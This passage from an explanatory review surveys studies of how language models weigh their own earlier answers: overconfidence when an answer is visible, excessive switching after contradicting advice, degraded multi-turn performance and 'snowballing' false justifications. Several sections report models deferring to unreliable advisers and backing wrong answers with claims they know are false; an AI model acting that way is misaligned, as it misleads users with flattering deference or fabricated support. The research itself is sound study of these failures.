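3. The same prompt gives the answer of another language model, along with that model's accuracy (50% to 100%). This advice agrees with the first answer, contradicts it or is also just "xx".
4. The model gives a final answer.

The adviser didn't exist, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy as they liked.

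This design would be impossible with people, because they remember the answer they have just given and can't make a second judgement independent of it. A language model's only record of the exchange is the text, so deleting the answer from the text removes it completely. The two conditions use the same question, advice and model weights, and differ only in whether the answer is shown and in a sentence telling the model whether it can see its original answer.

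A "change of mind" here means that the final answer differs from the first, even if the model couldn't see the first. Without advice, Gemma changed about 12% of hidden answers (a figure implied by the published averages) and none of the visible ones. The changes came from random sampling and the new prompt. When advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the rates were 32.5% and 13.1%.

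Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average. Without advice, the model had no new information, so its confidence should have stayed the same. When the answer was hidden, its confidence barely changed.

Three other models showed the same bias:

| Model | Changed after contradiction, answer hidden | Changed after contradiction, answer shown | Rise in confidence from seeing the answer |
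|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often after agreement than after contradiction, so the researchers didn't analyse it further. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones.

A related bias affects how models describe the options they have chosen. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, had models choose between two candidates with equal numbers of good, bad and neutral traits, then interpret the neutral ones. Most of the 19 models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits in a favourable or balanced way, and all of them interpreted the rejected candidate's unfavourably. In a separate test, models had to recall which option had which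 features, and larger models in the same family tended to be less biased.

### Too much weight on contradiction

The second finding of Kumaran and colleagues is that models react too strongly to advice that contradicts them. The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule. If a model has confidence *p* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* picks the other option, the model's new confidence should be:

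*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Suppose the model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. The model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), which is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. It should still keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if its initial confidence was below the adviser's accuracy.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence:

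| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Should switch if confidence is below | Switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

So at 80% confidence, Gemma would usually have switched to the answer of an adviser with 70% accuracy. The first row is the most striking because an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-choice question is no better than chance, and the prompt included this fact.

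Averaged across all levels of accuracy, contradiction moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule. At that ratio, confidence in the example would drop from 0.80 to about 0.37 instead of 0.63. Agreement moved Gemma's confidence 1.1 times as far as it should have. The ratio for contradiction was 3.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 in GPT-4o, and both models also reacted to agreement roughly as they should have.

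Reacting more to contradiction than to agreement is not in itself a bias, because Bayes' rule often requires it. In the example, agreement from the adviser should raise confidence by 0.10, from 0.80 to 0.90, while contradiction from the same adviser should lower it by 0.17.

One possible cause is training on human preferences, which can make models defer to users. Kumaran and colleagues point out that simple deference would also make models overreact to agreement, which these models barely did. But they didn't compare models trained with and without human feedback, so the cause is still uncertain.

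### How stubbornness and caving can coexist

The two findings are compatible if a model has no single general level of stubbornness, but gains too much confidence when its answer is visible and loses too much when it is contradicted.

It is easiest to add these pushes in log-odds. Suppose that seeing its own answer adds 1.5 to a model's log-odds and contradiction subtracts 2.5. (For a 70% adviser, Bayes' rule would subtract only 0.85.) These invented numbers give the following confidence in the first answer:

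| Situation | Initial confidence of 0.80 | Initial confidence of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shown, no advice | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Answer shown, contradicted | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Answer hidden, contradicted | 0.25 | 0.11 |

The model tends to keep its answer in the first row and give it up in the last. In the middle row, it keeps the answer it was more confident in and gives up the other. GPT-4o is an extreme case. Without advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when it couldn't see that answer and 0.7% of the time when it could. When contradicted, it gave up most of its answers whether it could see them or not.

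Gemma's behaviour on other tasks is consistent with this. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to four-option factual questions, using three main inputs (initial confidence, the advice and whether the answer was visible). The same fitted model closely predicted Gemma's choices and confidence on school mathematics.

### The effect in newer models

A visible answer can also be useful, since it protects correct answers from bad advice. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested this in Qwen3.5-27B with questions that the model got right only some of the time. The advice was a note saying that another participant had picked a certain option, sometimes followed by an argument. Ni compared the model's final answers with and without its own earlier reasoning and answer in the conversation:

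| Outcome | Without the earlier answer | With the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers lost after a wrong note | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Correct answers lost after a wrong note with a false argument | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected with no note | 21.4% | 8.5% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a correct note | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a correct note with an explanation | 95.0% | 71.4% |

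The earlier answer made the model harder to mislead but harder to correct, particularly when the note gave no reasons. Whether giving an answer first helps overall depends on how often that answer is right and how good the advice usually is.

Ni also cites a 2026 experiment by Ni and Zou with several AI agents, in which hiding an agent's own earlier answer nearly doubled how often it adopted the majority's wrong answer. This comes close to replicating the comparison between shown and hidden answers.

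Caving seems to vary more between current models. Ni, Kumar and Chopra found that a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Caving also depends heavily on how the note is presented. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost never got wrong, a note without reasons did the most harm when placed just before the model answered, while a note with a false argument did the most harm when placed before the question, raising the error rate from 1% to 67%. Attributing the note to an authority instead of another participant raised the error rate by roughly 10 percentage points when the note had no argument and 25 when it had one. A single measure of how much a model overweights contradiction is therefore unlikely to apply to every conversation.

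### Early answers in long conversations

Users often reveal what they want a little at a time, so a model may answer before it has all the details. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The correct answer is 5 hours, but a model that replies before the last message might answer 3.

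In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages than when they came complete. Models given all the pieces in one message did 95% as well as with the original instructions, so splitting the text does not explain most of the drop. Performance fell about as much for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, as for the others.

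On programming and mathematics tasks, models scored an average of 30.9 out of 100 when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of a conversation, and 64.4 when they first attempted one in the last fifth. Scores were lower for early attempts even though starting early gave models more chances, since a conversation ended as soon as any attempt was correct. The models' answers also tended to get longer with each attempt, apparently because they kept assumptions that later messages had made obsolete. Even the correct programs were 27% longer than those written from complete instructions.

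The timing result is only suggestive, because tasks that provoke an early attempt may differ from the rest. A better comparison comes from conversations that ended with a message restating every piece. GPT-4o scored 76.6 in these conversations, up from 59.1 without the restatement. But it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation, so something in the earlier turns was still lowering its score by about 14 points.

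Laban and colleagues attribute the gap partly to models relying too much on their previous attempts. The restatement test can't isolate this cause, since the earlier turns also contained the user's messages and made the text longer. Hiding only the model's attempts, as the latitude experiment did with first answers, would show how much of the gap they cause. It would also be worth repeating the study on current models, since the best it included were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

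### Errors that snowball from the first word

An answer can also influence the rest of the same reply. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are too hard to solve in one pass through the network, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then gave an explanation. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false claim that 13 × 745 = 9677.

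In a new conversation, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9677. Overall, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims in its own explanations when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Many of these mistakes were therefore not gaps in knowledge. The models had picked an answer with their first word and then written a justification for it. (The correct reply to these follow-up questions was generally "No", so a habit of saying "No" could account for some of the rejections.)

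Telling the models to think step by step before answering sharply reduced their error rate, to zero on one of the three sets of questions and to at most 10% and 30% on the other two. Reasoning models do this by default, so the problem is now less common in its original form. But a mistake early in the reasoning can have the same effect as a wrong first word. When the models still got a question wrong after reasoning, their text nearly always contained a claim they could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

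### Walking to the car wash

Reasoning before answering doesn't always help. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B one question 210 times, under five system prompts and with reasoning switched on or off. In the question, a user wants to get their car washed 100 meters away and can't decide whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation in the other 6 runs, so 95% of its clear recommendations were wrong.

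Nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning on, but even then the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, depending on the prompt. Reasoning seemed to help more at first, but a limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off many runs before they reached an answer, and the apparent benefit disappeared when Jo raised the limit to 4,096.

The failure rate was highest with a prompt that imposed a fixed answer format, including a slot for an "Action". With this prompt, the model recommended walking in every run, in both modes. Jo suggests that the slot locks in the answer. Another prompt combined the same format with details about the user, and its failure rate with reasoning on was 85%. The evidence for Jo's suggestion is thin, because each rate comes from 20 sampled runs, and the gap between 85% and 100% is only three runs.

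The study also doesn't establish that the model was holding to an earlier answer. The model may instead have overlooked, each time it worked through the question, that the car had to make the trip. Jo looked for an earlier commitment with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Applied to activations from just before the answer, the oracle gave "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. It also gave "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". Jo calls these results preliminary, and a strong leaning toward "walk" would explain them at least as well as a settled choice. The study tested only one question on one small model.

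### Why an answer gains weight

Choice-supportive bias in language models has at least three possible explanations. A model may have learned from human writing that people usually stand by what they have said. It may treat its earlier answer as evidence about the question. Or having the answer in the prompt may simply make the model more likely to repeat it.

The second explanation is that the model counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a model has 75% confidence in an answer, sees that answer in the prompt and treats it as advice from an independent source with 75% accuracy. Bayes' rule would then raise its confidence to 90%. But the answer came from the same network and the same evidence, so seeing it should not change the model's confidence. In the second-order account of confidence, by contrast, a person's own choice does give them new information.

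Kumaran and colleagues ran three further tests on Gemma that help to separate the explanations:

- They asked which of two numbers was even and showed the wrong number as the model's first answer. Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real, correct answer. This rules out blind copying.
- They invented cities and put all the latitudes in the prompt. Seeing its first answer still reduced Gemma's changes of mind, from 33.2% to 17.2%. The bias therefore doesn't depend on text in the prompt outweighing facts stored in the weights.
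- They told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. The bias vanished, with change rates of 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible.

The last result favours learned self-consistency. If any answer in the prompt influenced Gemma equally, the label shouldn't have mattered. The evidence explanation is still partly plausible, because the prompt said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and Gemma may have discounted its answer for that reason. However, Gemma readily followed an adviser with 50% accuracy, so it did not generally ignore unreliable sources.

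Ni found the opposite. In Qwen3.5-27B, a correct worked answer reduced the effect of a wrong note by 22.3 points when the conversation presented the answer as the model's own and by 22.2 points when the prompt quoted it as another participant's. When a false argument was attached to the note, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. Most of the protection therefore didn't depend on whose answer it was said to be, which fits the second and third explanations better than the first.

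The results may conflict because Gemma received only a single letter, while Qwen received several sentences of reasoning, which are useful evidence no matter who wrote them. When Ni cut the model's own earlier turn down to its conclusion, the turn gave 8.8 points less protection against a false argument. The equivalent test with another participant's conclusion gave no clear result because too many replies exceeded the length limit.

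Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, also varied the stated author of an answer. This changed how models rated the answer, but in a matched test all 34 model versions corrected every wrong answer, whoever was named as its author. Because no model failed, the test can't show whether the stated author affects models' willingness to correct mistakes.

When a choice is arbitrary, putting an answer in the prompt is enough to make a model hold to it. Shkolnikov picked one of several options by random sampling and added the pick to the conversation. The model's later preference followed the pick in about 99% of cases, and so did its explanations. The task requires keeping to an arbitrary choice, so this isn't overcommitment, but it shows that a model can adopt and justify a choice only because it is in the text.

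None of these results requires a decision module. Hiding Gemma's first answer removed the bias, so the bias depends on the visible text and not on a decision stored elsewhere. The internal state that forms after an answer could carry the effect, but that state also depends on the text. A model could give too much weight to its earlier answers whether or not it has a separate decision stage.

A sharper test of the three explanations would be to show a model an answer letter, attribute it either to that model or to another one, and state the same accuracy for both. If the model has learned to be self-consistent, it should keep the letter more often when the letter is labeled as its own. If it treats the letter as evidence, the stated accuracy should matter but the label shouldn't. If seeing the letter in the text just makes the model more likely to repeat it, neither should matter much.
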